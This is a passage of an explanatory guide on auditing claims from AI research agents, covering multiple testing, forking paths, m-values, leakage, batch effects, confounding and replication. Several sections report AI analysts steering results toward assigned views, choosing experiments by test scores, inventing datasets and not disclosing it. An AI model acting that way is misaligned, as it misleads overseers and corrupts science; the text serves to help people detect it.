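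The procedure also needs all the p-values at once, which an agent that runs for months never has. Online methods set each threshold before the next test. Under one such rule, the agent starts with a budget of 0.05 and allots half of it to the first test, a sixth to the second, a twelfth to the third, and so on. The threshold is therefore 0.025 for the first test and, if there are no discoveries, about 0.000005 by the hundredth. The first discovery adds a new budget of 0.05 and each later one adds 0.10, divided among the tests that follow in the same proportions. A first discovery at test 100 would bring the threshold back up to about 0.025. The false discovery rate stays at or below 10% however long the agent runs, if the p-values are independent and each is valid given what the agent already knew when it chose the test.

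That last condition is easy to break. If the agent plots 5,000 proteins against heart failure, picks the one with the steepest line and tests only that protein, the log contains one test even though the search size is 5,000.

### One question, many defensible analyses

Counting hypotheses understates the amount of searching, because an analyst can test the same hypothesis in many ways. To test whether a protein predicts heart failure, the analyst must decide which patients to exclude, whether to adjust for kidney function, and which medical codes count as heart failure. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken called these choices a "garden of forking paths".

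In a small demonstration in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) told one agent to find evidence in a US health survey that people with more vitamin D in their blood are less depressed, and another to find no link. Both agents had to use defensible methods, and both succeeded. The first got a p-value of 0.0006 and the second got 0.855.

Those agents were told to reach a particular result, but Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) found in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* that giving an agent a belief can be enough to influence the result it reports. They chose four questions on which researchers disagree, such as whether immigration changes public support for the welfare state. Each agent received an instruction to analyse the data rigorously and a persona, which was a short paragraph that assigned it a view on the question. In each of ten rounds, the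 agent fitted ten statistical models and looked at the results before planning the next ten. It then chose one of its 100 specifications (complete sets of analytical choices) to report. Miao and colleagues ran 20 agents with each persona on each question, 160 in all.

Agents with a pro-immigration persona tended to report that immigration raises support for welfare, while agents with the opposite persona tended to report that it lowers support. The gap between the two groups' average estimates was 72% as large as the gap between human research teams with opposing views who had analysed the same survey. Miao and colleagues then shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years, which destroyed any real link with welfare attitudes. The gap shrank from 0.020 to 0.008, but the two groups still reached opposite conclusions from noise alone.

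The logs show that the two groups got nearly identical results in the first round and that the gap widened as the rounds went on. When a simple model showed a slightly negative effect, an anti-immigration agent took it as evidence, while a pro-immigration agent attributed it to differences between countries and planned further adjustments. Agents also drifted towards measures that supported their assigned view. Specifications that used the number of immigrants already in a country leaned strongly negative, and those that used the yearly flow leaned positive. At the end, agents tended to pick a specification that favoured their assigned view more than their average one did.

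Reviewers found no major errors in most of the reported analyses. An AI reviewer passed 137 of the 160 (86%). Human reviewers with doctoral-level statistical training judged a sample of 40, with three reviewers per analysis, and a majority passed 31 of them (78%). The humans agreed with one another only weakly, so these pass rates are rough. The reviewers were not careless. Each summary they read was about as detailed as a published paper and described a reasonable analysis, but they did not see the other 99 specifications.

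One run took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68. For $168, someone could buy 100 runs and choose among 10,000 specifications.

*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) reports a larger experiment, with 4,946 runs, four models and three datasets. An AI auditor that read the full transcripts passed 67% of the runs. In some early trials, agents had invented their results. Agents whose prompt encouraged them to hunt for support found the hypothesis supported 34 to 66 percentage points more often, depending on the dataset, than agents with a sceptical prompt. A belief alone made only a modest difference. This seems to conflict with the result from Miao and colleagues, but their agents also barely differed in the first round. A belief may matter mainly when an agent has many chances to act on it.

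Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, tried to get AI analysts to agree. They gave 150 agents the same stock-market data and six hypotheses, then had AI reviewers criticise the reports. Many agents changed their methods, but the spread of estimates stayed almost the same. Showing the agents the five top-rated reports did narrow the spread, largely because the agents copied those reports. On one question, most agents that had measured trading volume in dollars switched to counting shares, while most that had counted shares switched to dollars. So agreement among AI analysts that have read one another's work is weak evidence that they are right.

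### The m-value

Since agents can log everything they try, they can also map the forking paths. Miao and colleagues propose the m-value, short for "multiverse value", to measure how unusual a reported result is among the analyses that someone could reasonably have run. A p-value keeps the analysis fixed and imagines new data. An m-value keeps the data fixed and imagines new analyses:

m = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses with a result at or below the reported one) and (share with a result at or above it)

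Miao and colleagues estimated it for the immigration question by running agents with pro-immigration, anti-immigration and neutral personas. They collected about 6,000 specifications and kept the 4,392 that passed an AI review. This cost about $100, and the same collection can be used to check every published claim on the question. One human team had reported an effect 12.2 standard errors below zero. Its m-value was 0.03, meaning only about 66 of the 4,392 specifications gave a result that low.

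If the human teams had picked their analyses at random from this collection, 5% of their results would have had an m-value below 0.05. In fact, 13.5% did, as did 40% of the statistically significant results. Miao and colleagues take this as a sign of selective reporting. That is plausible, but about a fifth of the human analyses used types of model the agents never tried, and some may look extreme for that reason.

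An m-value depends on the agents that produced the collection. Switching to another company's model changed the m-values little here, with a rank correlation of 0.93 between the two sets. But different models can miss the same methods. All 150 of Gao and Xiao's agents estimated trends with the same basic method, and none used an approach that 58% of human teams had chosen for a similar task.

More seriously, a typical result can be wrong. If a flaw in the data affects every analysis, a false claim gets a reassuring m-value. A correct result can also look suspicious because it is unusual, which happens when only one specification in a hundred handles a difficulty correctly.

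The m-value also doesn't account for how many questions the agent tested. Suppose an agent tests 2,000 proteins and reports the one with the strongest link to heart failure. Other analysts who look at that protein in the same data may find the link whatever method they use, so the m-value will be unremarkable. It reflects only how the agent analysed that protein, so an overseer still has to count the other proteins tested and correct for them.

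### Which records to demand

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) examines Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that carry out machine-learning research and write papers about it. Both systems run several experiments and then score them to decide which to pursue or report. That decision should not depend on results from the test data, because choosing by those results makes the test part of the search.

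To test whether the systems did this, Luo and colleagues took sets of five experiments and reversed their test results, so that the experiment with the best training and validation results had the worst test result. They changed nothing else. Agent Laboratory chose the experiment with the best training and validation results in 78.5% of trials before the reversal and 43.5% after it. For The AI Scientist v2, the figure fell from 82% to 31.5%. After the reversal, The AI Scientist v2 also chose the experiment with the worst training and validation results in 49% of trials, which it had never done before.

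In a separate experiment, Luo and colleagues flipped 20% or 30% of the labels at random, so no valid method should score much above 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% accuracy in three of its 20 runs. In those runs it had used a small subset of the data or made up its own dataset, and it did not always disclose this in its papers.

Luo and colleagues then measured how well an AI auditor could spot four kinds of problem, including selection by test results and training on test data. Half of the projects had the problem in question, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The auditor was right 51% of the time when it had only the final paper, and 74% when it also had the logs and code. A stronger model might do better with the logs, but no model can find discarded experiments in a paper that omits them.

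Even 74% is not very good. With the logs and code, the auditor caught 78% of the problems but also raised a false alarm on 30% of the sound projects. If 10 in 100 projects had a given problem, the auditor would flag about 35, and only about 8 of those would have it. The auditor is useful for deciding which projects a person should examine, but the hospital could not accept or reject a claim based on its verdict alone.

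The practical rule is to demand the record of the search along with the result, and to get it from the software that ran the analyses. An agent's own summary of what it tried is one more output that needs checking. For the heart-failure score, the hospital should ask for:

- every analysis in the order it ran, including the failed and abandoned ones, with its code and data
- every occasion on which the system saw results from the test data
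- the prompts, which Bertran and colleagues think researchers should publish as routinely as their code
- the rule that selected the final score
- the number of other agents or earlier sessions that worked on the same data

The last item is easy to overlook. A developer who runs 20 agents and submits the best one can hand over a complete and accurate log of that agent's work that covers only a twentieth of the search. If the developer can't supply these records, the hospital should give the reported p-value almost no weight and rely on data the system never had. Preregistration prevents much of the problem because it fixes the analysis before anyone sees the outcomes.

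### Comparing the pattern with chance

If the hospital has the code, it can sometimes avoid counting by building a null model, a simulation of the results that would appear if the claimed pattern did not exist. It could shuffle the column that records who developed heart failure, run the entire search again on the shuffled data, and note the AUROC of the best score. After 100 repeats, it would know how high an AUROC the search tends to produce by chance. If the real score's AUROC is higher than all 100, luck in the search is an unlikely explanation. The shuffling must happen before the search begins, because shuffling only for the final test ignores everything the system tried along the way. This method does not catch a flaw in data collection, because shuffling also breaks the link between the flaw and the disease.

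Another kind of null model keeps the outcomes and replaces the features with random ones. A well-known example comes from breast cancer research, where many studies had argued that some biological process drives the disease because a gene signature of that process predicted how long patients lived. *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome* (Venet, Dumont and Detours, 2011) tested signatures with no plausible link to breast cancer. In data from 295 Dutch patients, a signature of how blood cells respond to laughter after a meal was significantly associated with survival, as was a signature from the brains of mice that had suffered "social defeat".

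Venet and colleagues drew gene signatures at random from the genome and found that 77% of them predicted breast-cancer survival with a p-value below 0.05. Among random signatures with more than 100 genes, over 90% did. They then compared 47 published breast-cancer signatures with random signatures of the same size. At the usual 5% threshold, 28 of the 47 were not significantly better than random signatures, and 11 were worse than the median random signature.

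Correcting for the number of tests would not have exposed this. Of the individual genes, 26% were associated with survival at the 0.05 level, and 17% still were after controlling the false discovery rate. These associations are real, because fast-dividing tumours are more dangerous and the activity of more than half of the genes on the chip rises or falls with the rate of cell division. When Venet and colleagues adjusted for that rate, the signatures lost almost all of their predictive power. A small p-value showed that a signature was related to survival, but the studies also needed to show that it was more closely related than an arbitrary handful of genes.

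Even if a signature only tracks cell division, a hospital can still use it to predict survival, though a cheaper test might give the same information.

*A Tumor initiating cell-enriched prognostic signature for HER2+:ERα− breast cancer*, which defends a signature of its own, objects that the unrelated signatures had fairly weak effects and that Venet and colleagues tested them on only one cohort. The first point is fair. The second is true of the laughter and mouse signatures, but Venet and colleagues also compared the 47 published signatures with random genes in a second cohort, where only about 30% of the signatures did better.

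Another part of the same defence is that a signature with a genuine biological basis will work in several cohorts while a random one will fail. This is broadly right, but a large search can find random signatures that work in several cohorts by chance. *A multi-gene signature predicts outcome in patients with pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma* describes a test of more than 5 million random signatures. Of these, 1,138 were significantly associated with patients' outcomes in each of three cohorts, but none was in a fourth after correction for multiple testing. Someone who had searched the 5 million and published one of the 1,138 could have claimed three successful validations.

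### Auditing an AI scientist

KOSMOS is an AI system that takes a dataset and a research goal, works for up to 12 hours and writes up its discoveries. Its developers, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), report in *Kosmos* that an average run includes 166 data-analysis tasks and 42,000 lines of code, and produces three or four reports. They asked scientists to check 102 statements from these reports. The scientists could reproduce 85.5% of the statements based on data analysis, but judged only 57.9% of the interpretive ones accurate. Reproducing an analysis, like rerunning the heart-failure network, does not rule out that the pattern arose by chance.

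Nusrat and Nusrat (2025), in *When AI Does Science*, used random genes to audit three hypotheses KOSMOS proposed about radiation. The second hypothesis involved two genes, so it has two rows here.

| Claim | Data | Result | Random genes or gene sets that did at least as well | Auditors' verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity of five DNA-damage genes before radiation predicts the response of p53, a protein that reacts to DNA damage | 4 cell lines | correlation of −0.40 | 75.6% | False |
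| Activity of the gene OGT predicts how far radiation suppresses one group of genes | 16 breast-cancer cell lines | correlation of 0.23 | 34.1% | Not supported |
| Activity of the gene CDO1 predicts how far radiation activates another group of genes | the same 16 cell lines | correlation of 0.70 | 0.39% | Well supported |
| A 12-gene signature predicts the return of prostate cancer after radiotherapy and hormone treatment | 248 patients | concordance index of 0.613 | 1.7% | Plausible but uncertain |

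The first verdict is too strong. Four cell lines have 24 possible orders, and two of those give a perfect correlation, one positive and one negative. So even a perfect correlation would have had a p-value of 2/24, or about 0.08. The data don't support the hypothesis, but four cell lines were too few to settle it.

The prostate signature is harder to judge. Its concordance index, which resembles AUROC but measures how well the score predicts the order in which patients relapse, was 0.613, a modest success. Only 1.7% of random 12-gene signatures matched it. But 37% matched or beat its hazard ratio, which measures how much the risk of relapse rises with the score, so Nusrat and Nusrat were cautious about the signature. They suspect that it mostly tracks cell division, as many breast-cancer signatures do. However, the hazard ratio may be a poor basis for comparison because its size also depends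 on how much a score varies between patients.

CDO1 did best in the audit. Nusrat and Nusrat compared it with 10,000 random genes and call it a clear outlier, because only 39 had a correlation as strong (an empirical p-value of 0.0039). But a person has roughly 20,000 protein-coding genes, and at that rate about 78 of them would have a correlation as strong as CDO1's. If KOSMOS searched them all for a strong correlation, it could have returned any of those 78.

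Most of the 78 genes could be noise. With only 16 cell lines, about 0.25% of genes, or about 50 out of 20,000, would reach a correlation of 0.70 in one direction or the other even if no gene were related to the response. Because many genes rise and fall together, the number that do so by chance could easily be much higher or lower in any one dataset, so 78 is not clearly more than chance would produce.

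The verdict therefore depends on how KOSMOS chose CDO1. If it picked the gene from the literature before looking at these data, the p-value of 0.0039 is valid and the correlation is decent evidence. If it chose the best of several candidates by their correlations in the same 16 cell lines, the p-value needs a Bonferroni or similar correction, and with Bonferroni it stays below 0.05 only if there were 12 candidates or fewer. With 50 independent candidates, the chance that at least one would correlate this strongly by luck is about 18%.

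Nusrat and Nusrat published KOSMOS's prompts and reports, but in their audit they do not state how many genes it screened. They do state that KOSMOS had analysed the same datasets that they used to check its claims. They suggest that published work on metabolism may have guided KOSMOS towards CDO1, which would help. According to Mitchener and colleagues, KOSMOS links every statement in its reports to the code or paper behind it. A reader can therefore trace CDO1 back to an analysis, but counting the rejected genes would require the analyses that never reached a report.

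Until someone supplies that count, CDO1 is better described as a candidate worth testing than as "well supported". A cheap test would be to measure CDO1, and no other gene, in 16 new breast-cancer cell lines. If the gene has no connection with the response, the chance of another positive correlation of 0.70 or more is about 1 in 800.

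## Checking for artifacts in the data

A pattern can survive every correction for searching and still be an artifact, because those corrections account only for chance. Suppose the heart-failure patients' blood spent longer in a freezer than everyone else's. The measured proteins would really differ between the two groups, and the p-value would get smaller as the dataset grew. The hospital also has to check how people collected and prepared the data.

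### Leakage

Leakage occurs when a model is developed using information that it would not have in legitimate use. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) describes eight types in three groups. Sometimes the test data influence the training, for instance because the dataset contains duplicates. Sometimes a feature reveals the answer, as in a study that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether people took drugs for it. And sometimes the test data don't represent the cases that the claim is about, as in an autism study that left out borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose.

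Kapoor and Narayanan found reports of leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. By May 2024, the list on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had grown to 30 fields and 648 papers. These counts don't show how common leakage is, because the papers weren't a random sample. They are probably too low, since most reviewers read the papers but not the code.

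Kapoor and Narayanan also examined 12 studies that predicted civil wars and had shared their full code and data. Four of the 12 claimed that complex machine-learning models did better than logistic regression, a much older and simpler method. Kapoor and Narayanan found leakage in all four of these studies and in none of the other eight. After they corrected the errors, the complex models' lead in AUROC vanished in three studies and fell from 0.14 to 0.01 in the fourth.

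Some of the errors look harmless. For example, researchers fill gaps in records about countries with estimates. If they compute the estimates from the whole dataset before setting the test data aside, the training data will contain information about the test cases. According to Princeton University, nobody could have caught any of the civil-war errors by reading the papers. Kapoor and Narayanan propose that researchers answer 21 questions about possible leakage. This would have exposed all four cases, but a reader still needs the code and data to confirm the answers.

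The main check is to redo the preprocessing in each round of cross-validation. Analysts divide the data into parts called folds, perhaps ten of them. For each fold, they train a model on the other nine and test it on that one. They should fill gaps, rescale measurements and choose proteins afresh each time, using only the nine training folds. In their textbook *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman show the error that results from skipping this step. They simulated 50 patients with 5,000 random features unrelated to the outcome. When they picked the 100 best features using all 50 patients before cross-validating, the estimated error rate was 3%, although the true rate was 50%.

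Kapoor and Narayanan count any preprocessing on the full dataset as leakage. Diaz-Uriarte and colleagues allow an exception for steps that ignore the outcome, such as dropping proteins that barely vary. The stricter rule seems better for an overseer, since following it takes only computer time. In *Bias in Machine Learning Associated With Weak Baselines*, Ellis and Patel tested how leakage affected models of 607 diseases in UK Biobank, using blood proteins and demographic data. Errors such as rescaling the data before splitting them raised the mean AUROC by 5% to 30%.

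### Batch effects

A batch effect is a difference between samples caused by when, where or how someone processed them. In 2007 Richard Spielman and colleagues reported that 1,097 of 4,197 genes differed in activity between people of European and Asian descent. Joshua Akey and colleagues then found that the laboratory had processed most of the European samples in 2003 and 2004, and all of the Asian samples in 2005 and 2006. When they adjusted for the year, the evidence for the differences disappeared. Some of the differences may still be real, but the dates overlapped too little to separate the effect of ancestry from the effect of the year.

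To see how strong a batch effect can be, suppose the developers of the heart-failure score used blood from 100 patients and 100 healthy people. Laboratory A processed samples from 80 of the patients and 20 of the healthy people, and laboratory B processed the rest. Someone who ignores the blood and guesses "heart failure" for every sample from laboratory A and "healthy" for every sample from laboratory B will be right about 80 patients and 80 healthy people, an accuracy of 80%. The p-value for the link between laboratory and disease is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷, far below even the genome-wide threshold.

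The laboratory label also has an AUROC of 0.80. It correctly orders 6,400 of the 10,000 pairs of one patient and one healthy person, because in those pairs the patient's sample went to A and the healthy person's to B. It orders 400 pairs backwards and ties on the other 3,200.

Now suppose the proteins reveal which laboratory a sample came from, and the score combines this with a weak but real signal that orders 60% of the same-laboratory pairs correctly. The score's AUROC is (6,400 + 0.6 × 3,200) / 10,000, or about 0.83. It would also be about 0.83 on held-out samples from the same two laboratories, but only 0.60 at a hospital that sends all its blood samples to one laboratory.

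One check is to train a model to predict the laboratory from the proteins, using only healthy people so that the model can't infer the laboratory from signs of the disease. If the model does no better than guessing, the heart-failure score probably doesn't depend on the laboratory.

Another check is to shuffle the outcomes within each laboratory, then retrain and test the model. Laboratory A still has 80 samples labeled as patients and 20 labeled as healthy, but the labels are assigned at random. This preserves the link between laboratory and disease, so the AUROC expected by chance is about 0.80, compared with about 0.50 if the whole dataset were shuffled. With 200 people, the standard deviation across shuffles is roughly 0.016, so the observed 0.83 is only about two standard deviations above chance, which is modest evidence of a real signal.

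If laboratory A had processed every patient and laboratory B every healthy person, there would be no same-laboratory pairs to compare, and no analysis could separate the effect of the disease from that of the laboratory. Software that removes differences between batches would also remove any trace of the disease. It can also create a new artifact, as it did in the cancer microbiome study. The developers can avoid this problem by spreading patients and healthy people across the batches from the start. If it is too late for that, they can reprocess stored samples in random order.

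### Confounding

A confounder is a third factor that influences both the feature and the outcome. Age, for example, changes many blood proteins and also raises the risk of heart failure, so a score based on those proteins could predict heart failure just by measuring age. That score would give the hospital no new information, because the hospital already knows its patients' ages. Diaz-Uriarte and colleagues write that purely predictive studies don't have to worry about confounders, which is true up to a point, but a study also needs to check whether its score predicts better than age alone.

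To detect confounding, researchers can use a negative-control outcome, which the suspected confounder would affect but the feature should not. For example, many studies had found that older people who got a flu vaccine were much less likely to die in winter. Lisa Jackson and colleagues (2006) studied more than 72,000 people aged 65 and over, and included deaths before the flu season began, when the vaccine had no flu to prevent. Vaccinated people's risk of death was 61% lower than unvaccinated people's before the season and 44% lower during it. Healthier people were evidently more likely to get vaccinated. The vaccine may still have saved lives, but the difference in winter deaths was a poor measure of how many.

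The hospital could test whether the heart-failure score also predicts cataracts, which become more common with age. If the score predicts cataracts about as well as it predicts heart failure, it is probably measuring age or general ill health.

### Population stratification

Population stratification is confounding by ancestry. Many genetic variants are more common in some ancestry groups than in others, and these groups may also differ in height because of diet or other living conditions. A variant that is more common in the taller group will then seem to increase height even if it has no effect on height.

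From 2012, several research groups reported that natural selection had favoured height-increasing genetic variants in northern Europe. Most relied on GIANT, a consortium that had pooled 79 height studies covering 253,288 people. One analysis found that the more strongly a height-increasing variant was associated with height, the more it tended to have spread in Britain over roughly the past 2,000 years. The correlation was only 0.078, but its p-value was 1.55 × 10⁻⁶⁵.

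*Polygenic adaptation on height is overestimated due to uncorrected stratification* (Sohail, Maier and colleagues, 2019) repeated the analysis with 336,474 people of British ancestry in UK Biobank and found a correlation of almost zero (p = 0.077). Several of its authors had worked on the earlier studies. *Reduced signal for polygenic adaptation of height in UK Biobank* (Berg, Harpak and colleagues, 2019) also found that the evidence for selection became much weaker or disappeared.

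GIANT and UK Biobank otherwise agree closely about the genetics of height. The bias in each variant's estimated effect was tiny, but the analysis combined more than four million variants, and their biases tended to be in the same direction. Sohail and colleagues found this by comparing the estimated effects with the main axes of ancestry. Variants that were more common in Britain than in Tuscany tended to appear height-increasing in GIANT but not in UK Biobank.

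The earlier researchers had tried to rule out this danger by comparing siblings. Brothers and sisters have the same ancestors, so stratification cannot explain the differences between them. The evidence for selection held up in a study of about 17,500 sibling pairs. But as Berg and colleagues recount, a computational bug had left the ancestry bias in the published sibling data. The evidence disappeared in the corrected data, which the study's investigators released in 2018. An overseer who relies on a check therefore needs to see its code too.

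Some selection for height may still have occurred. Howe, Nivard and colleagues (2022), in *Within-sibship genome-wide association analyses decrease bias in estimates of direct genetic effects*, combined data from 178,076 siblings. Comparing siblings with each other gave a correlation of 0.012 (interval 0.003 to 0.020), while the ordinary method gave 0.022. Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026), in *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, used DNA from 15,836 ancient people to test for changes over time. The trend in genetically predicted height had a p-value of 7 × 10⁻¹⁵⁹ before they corrected for ancestry and 0.21 afterwards.

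In their ordinary analysis, Howe and colleagues also found that genetic variants associated with more schooling tended to be associated with lower body mass index, with a genetic correlation of −0.32. Among siblings, the correlation was only −0.05, with an interval from −0.22 to 0.12. Genetic associations with most molecular measurements, such as cholesterol, changed little, so the size of the problem depends heavily on the trait.

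### Shortcut learning

Shortcut learning happens when a model learns a rule that works on its training and test data but fails when conditions change. The rule often relies on a batch effect or a confounder that nobody meant the model to use.

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital and 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health. A network trained on images from both had an AUROC of 0.931 on new images from the same two places, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana.

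After outside review, Zech and colleagues tested a trivial rule that ignored the X-ray and ranked patients by how common pneumonia was at their hospital. On the pooled images from Mount Sinai and the NIH, this rule had an AUROC of 0.861, compared with 0.931 for the network. The rule cannot distinguish between patients at the same hospital, and the network also did much worse within each hospital, with an AUROC of 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. The network could easily have been using the same information as the rule, because a second network trained to identify the hospital was right for more than 99.9% of the images.

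Zech and colleagues then built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, that differed only in where the pneumonia cases came from. When 5% of patients at each hospital had pneumonia, the network did about as well on images from Indiana as on new images from the two training hospitals. When the rates were 9% at one and 1% at the other, its AUROC rose on the pooled test images but not on the Indiana images. The Indiana estimates are rough because only 39 patients there had pneumonia. Still, this experiment is stronger evidence of a shortcut than the drop from 0.931 to 0.815, which could have had many causes.

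### Running the checks

An overseer can run these checks in roughly this order. The first needs only a spreadsheet of who processed each sample, where and when, while most of the others need the developers' code or data.

| Check | Warning sign for the heart-failure score | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the outcome from metadata alone (laboratory, date, storage time, recruitment site) | An AUROC well above 0.5, especially one close to the score's own | Anything that nobody recorded |
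| Predict the batch from the proteins, among healthy people | The model identifies the laboratory | Batches that nobody labelled |
| Shuffle outcomes within batches and rerun the search | The shuffled data give nearly the same AUROC as the real data | Differences within a batch, such as the order in which the machine ran the samples |
| Try negative-control outcomes | The score predicts cataracts about as well as heart failure | Confounders that affect heart failure but not cataracts |
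| Rebuild the preprocessing inside each fold | The AUROC falls | Duplicate patients, and features that give away the outcome |
| Compare with a simple baseline | Age, sex and a standard risk score do nearly as well | Artifacts that help the protein score beat the baseline |

Comparing a score with a baseline often changes how impressive it looks. For most of the 607 diseases that Ellis and Patel studied, a model using only age, sex and education had a mean AUROC within 10% of that of a model that also used the molecular data. For heart disease and stroke, adding the molecular data to the usual risk calculators raised the AUROC by less than 5%. The proteins may still carry real information, but the hospital should ask for an estimate, with a confidence interval, of how much the score adds to what doctors already know, and give that more weight than the headline AUROC.

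A pattern that fails a check may still be real. The score from the two laboratories contained a real signal as well as the artifact, though the signal was much weaker than the developers would have reported. The hospital should lower its estimate of the score's accuracy and ask for a test on data without the flaw.

### Where the checks stop

All of these checks depend on someone recording the right variable or suspecting the right flaw, which can be hard. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, a study of COVID-19 X-rays, removed several known confounders, including large age differences between the groups, and cropped the images to the lungs. Its models still learned to separate COVID-19 from pneumonia by the source of the images. The researchers could only guess at the remaining clues. Hospitals might have used one X-ray machine only for COVID-19 patients,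 or sicker patients might have been lying down.

A strong model may also use traces that people cannot see. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays, a task that radiologists generally believe is almost impossible. The AUROC was between 0.91 and 0.99, even on datasets from hospitals outside the training data.

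Gichoya and colleagues tested the obvious explanations for how neural networks could predict a patient's race from medical images. Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUROC of 0.55, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body build reached only 0.65. The networks still did well after heavy filtering had left no recognisable anatomy in the images, and one ninth of an image was usually enough. They could not identify the cause. A network that diagnoses disease could therefore use race as a shortcut without anyone noticing it in the images. An overseer can test for this because hospitals record race, but nobody can run the same test for a trait that no hospital records.

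Later research has explained some of this. In *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, Sutariya and Petersen (2026) report that the view from which the X-ray was taken contributes a lot, and that counting how many pixels have each shade of grey is enough to predict race. They also stress that a network able to detect race does not necessarily use it. When they trained a network to diagnose disease and then tried to predict race from its internal features, the AUROC was only 0.64. Cropping the images to the lungs lowered the AUROC from 0.62 to 0.59 on another hospital's X-rays, with little effect on diagnosis, but made no difference on the original hospital's X-rays.

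Some surprising signals are real rather than artifacts. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* describes networks that predict age and sex from ultrasound videos of the heart, and these predictions remained accurate at other institutions. Doctors don't normally use such videos to estimate age, but hearts change with age and differ between the sexes. Predictions of race from the same videos did not transfer well and seemed to depend on confounders.

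In the ancient DNA study, the correction for ancestry that removed the trend in height left strong evidence of selection at 479 places in the genome. Of 38 places that earlier studies had reported, 18 passed the new test. Akbari and colleagues also repeated some of their analyses of complex traits with genetic effects measured in East Asians. Ancestry differences within East Asia are unrelated to those within Europe, so a signal that appears with both sets of effects is unlikely to come from stratification.

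If the hospital suspects a flaw it cannot name, it can likewise test the score on data that other people collected in a different way. But this test can miss a flaw that hospitals have in common. The prediction of race worked at many hospitals, even though part of the signal seems to come from how staff take the X-rays.

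## Replicating on held-out data and in independent cohorts

If the heart-failure score passes the checks for artifacts, the hospital can test it on new people. The simplest test uses held-out data. A more demanding one uses an independent cohort, a group of people whom other researchers recruited and measured.

### What to hold out and who keeps it

The choice of held-out data determines what a successful test can show. Holding out random patients tests whether the score relies on more than chance features of its training sample. Holding out whole hospitals also tests whether it works with other staff, equipment and patients, and holding out the latest years tests whether it still works after medicine has changed. All of one person's samples should stay on the same side of the split, because a network could otherwise recognise the person instead of the disease.

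Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, describe a model that predicts which COVID-19 patients will deteriorate in hospital. Its developers built it on data from 66,705 patients in England, Scotland and Wales, then tested it on 8,239 patients in London. The AUROC in London was 0.77 (interval 0.76 to 0.78), which is strong evidence that the model works in another region. Riley and colleagues still want it tested again, because vaccines and other treatments have arrived since then.

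A custodian other than the developers, such as the hospital, should keep the held-out data. The developers first commit to a model, a threshold, a population and a criterion for success. The custodian then runs the model on the data, reports the result, and logs every time anyone learns anything from the data.

### How many people the test needs

In 1982 James Hanley and Barbara McNeil published a formula for the standard error of an AUROC, which measures how far an estimate typically strays from the true value:

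SE = √{ [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁ × n₀) }

Here A is the AUROC, n₁ is the number of people with the disease (cases) and n₀ is the number without it (non-cases). Q₁ is the probability that two random cases both score above one random non-case, and Q₂ is the probability that one random case scores above two random non-cases. *Confidence intervals for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve* (2018) gives the derivation. The Q terms account for the overlap between pairs. A hundred cases and a hundred non-cases form 10,000 pairs, but each person appears in 100 of them, so the pairs give far less information than 10,000 independent comparisons would.

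Someone who knows only the AUROC, A, can approximate Q₁ as A / (2 − A) and Q₂ as 2A² / (1 + A). If the hospital expects an AUROC of 0.75, Q₁ is 0.60 and Q₂ is about 0.643. With 100 cases and 100 non-cases, the standard error is 0.034, and the 95% interval (1.96 standard errors either side) runs from about 0.68 to 0.82. Narrowing the interval to 0.03 either side takes about 500 cases and 500 non-cases.

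If 2% of people develop heart failure, finding 500 cases requires following 25,000 people. Scoring all 24,500 non-cases instead of 500 of them would narrow the interval only from ±0.03 to ±0.025, so the number of cases is the main constraint. *The utility of angiopoietin-2 and blood cell-derived biomarker indices*, a study of a blood marker in severe lung failure, used the same formula to plan for 41 cases and 152 other patients. The researchers considered the expected interval of 0.66 to 0.84 precise enough, though a marker at the bottom of that range would be much less useful than one at the top.

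The approximation works well in most conditions. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 1* compared it on 40 sets of results with a method that uses the full data, and found close agreement except where there were very few positives. The approximation assumes that the observations are independent, and according to *Artificial Intelligence for Breast MRI Lesion Classification*, it can understate the uncertainty when one patient contributes several samples. It also assumes few ties, so it doesn't suit a score that can only be high or low.

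### What counts as a replication

The least demanding criterion for replication is that the effect goes in the same direction. This can be informative when there are many claims to test and few people to test them on. *The genetic architecture of appendicular lean mass* tested 1,059 genetic variants associated with limb muscle mass in a much smaller sample of 7,452 South Asian people. Only one variant passed a threshold corrected for the number of tests, but 767 had effects in the same direction as in the original sample, when chance alone would give about 530. Many of the associations must be real, although the test cannot identify which ones.

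For a single score, the hospital should also look at the size of the effect. Suppose the developers claimed an AUROC of 0.75, and the test on 100 cases and 100 non-cases gives 0.62, with an interval from 0.54 to 0.70. The whole interval is above 0.5, the value expected from guessing, so the pattern may well exist, but the interval excludes the claimed 0.75. If the interval had run from 0.49 to 0.77, it would have included both values, and the hospital would have needed to recruit more people.

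Calibration is the agreement between predicted and observed risks. Of the people given a 10% risk by the score, about 10% should develop heart failure. AUROC cannot detect poor calibration because it depends only on how the score ranks people. If the score doubled everyone's estimated risk, its AUROC would stay the same, but doctors would treat many people unnecessarily.

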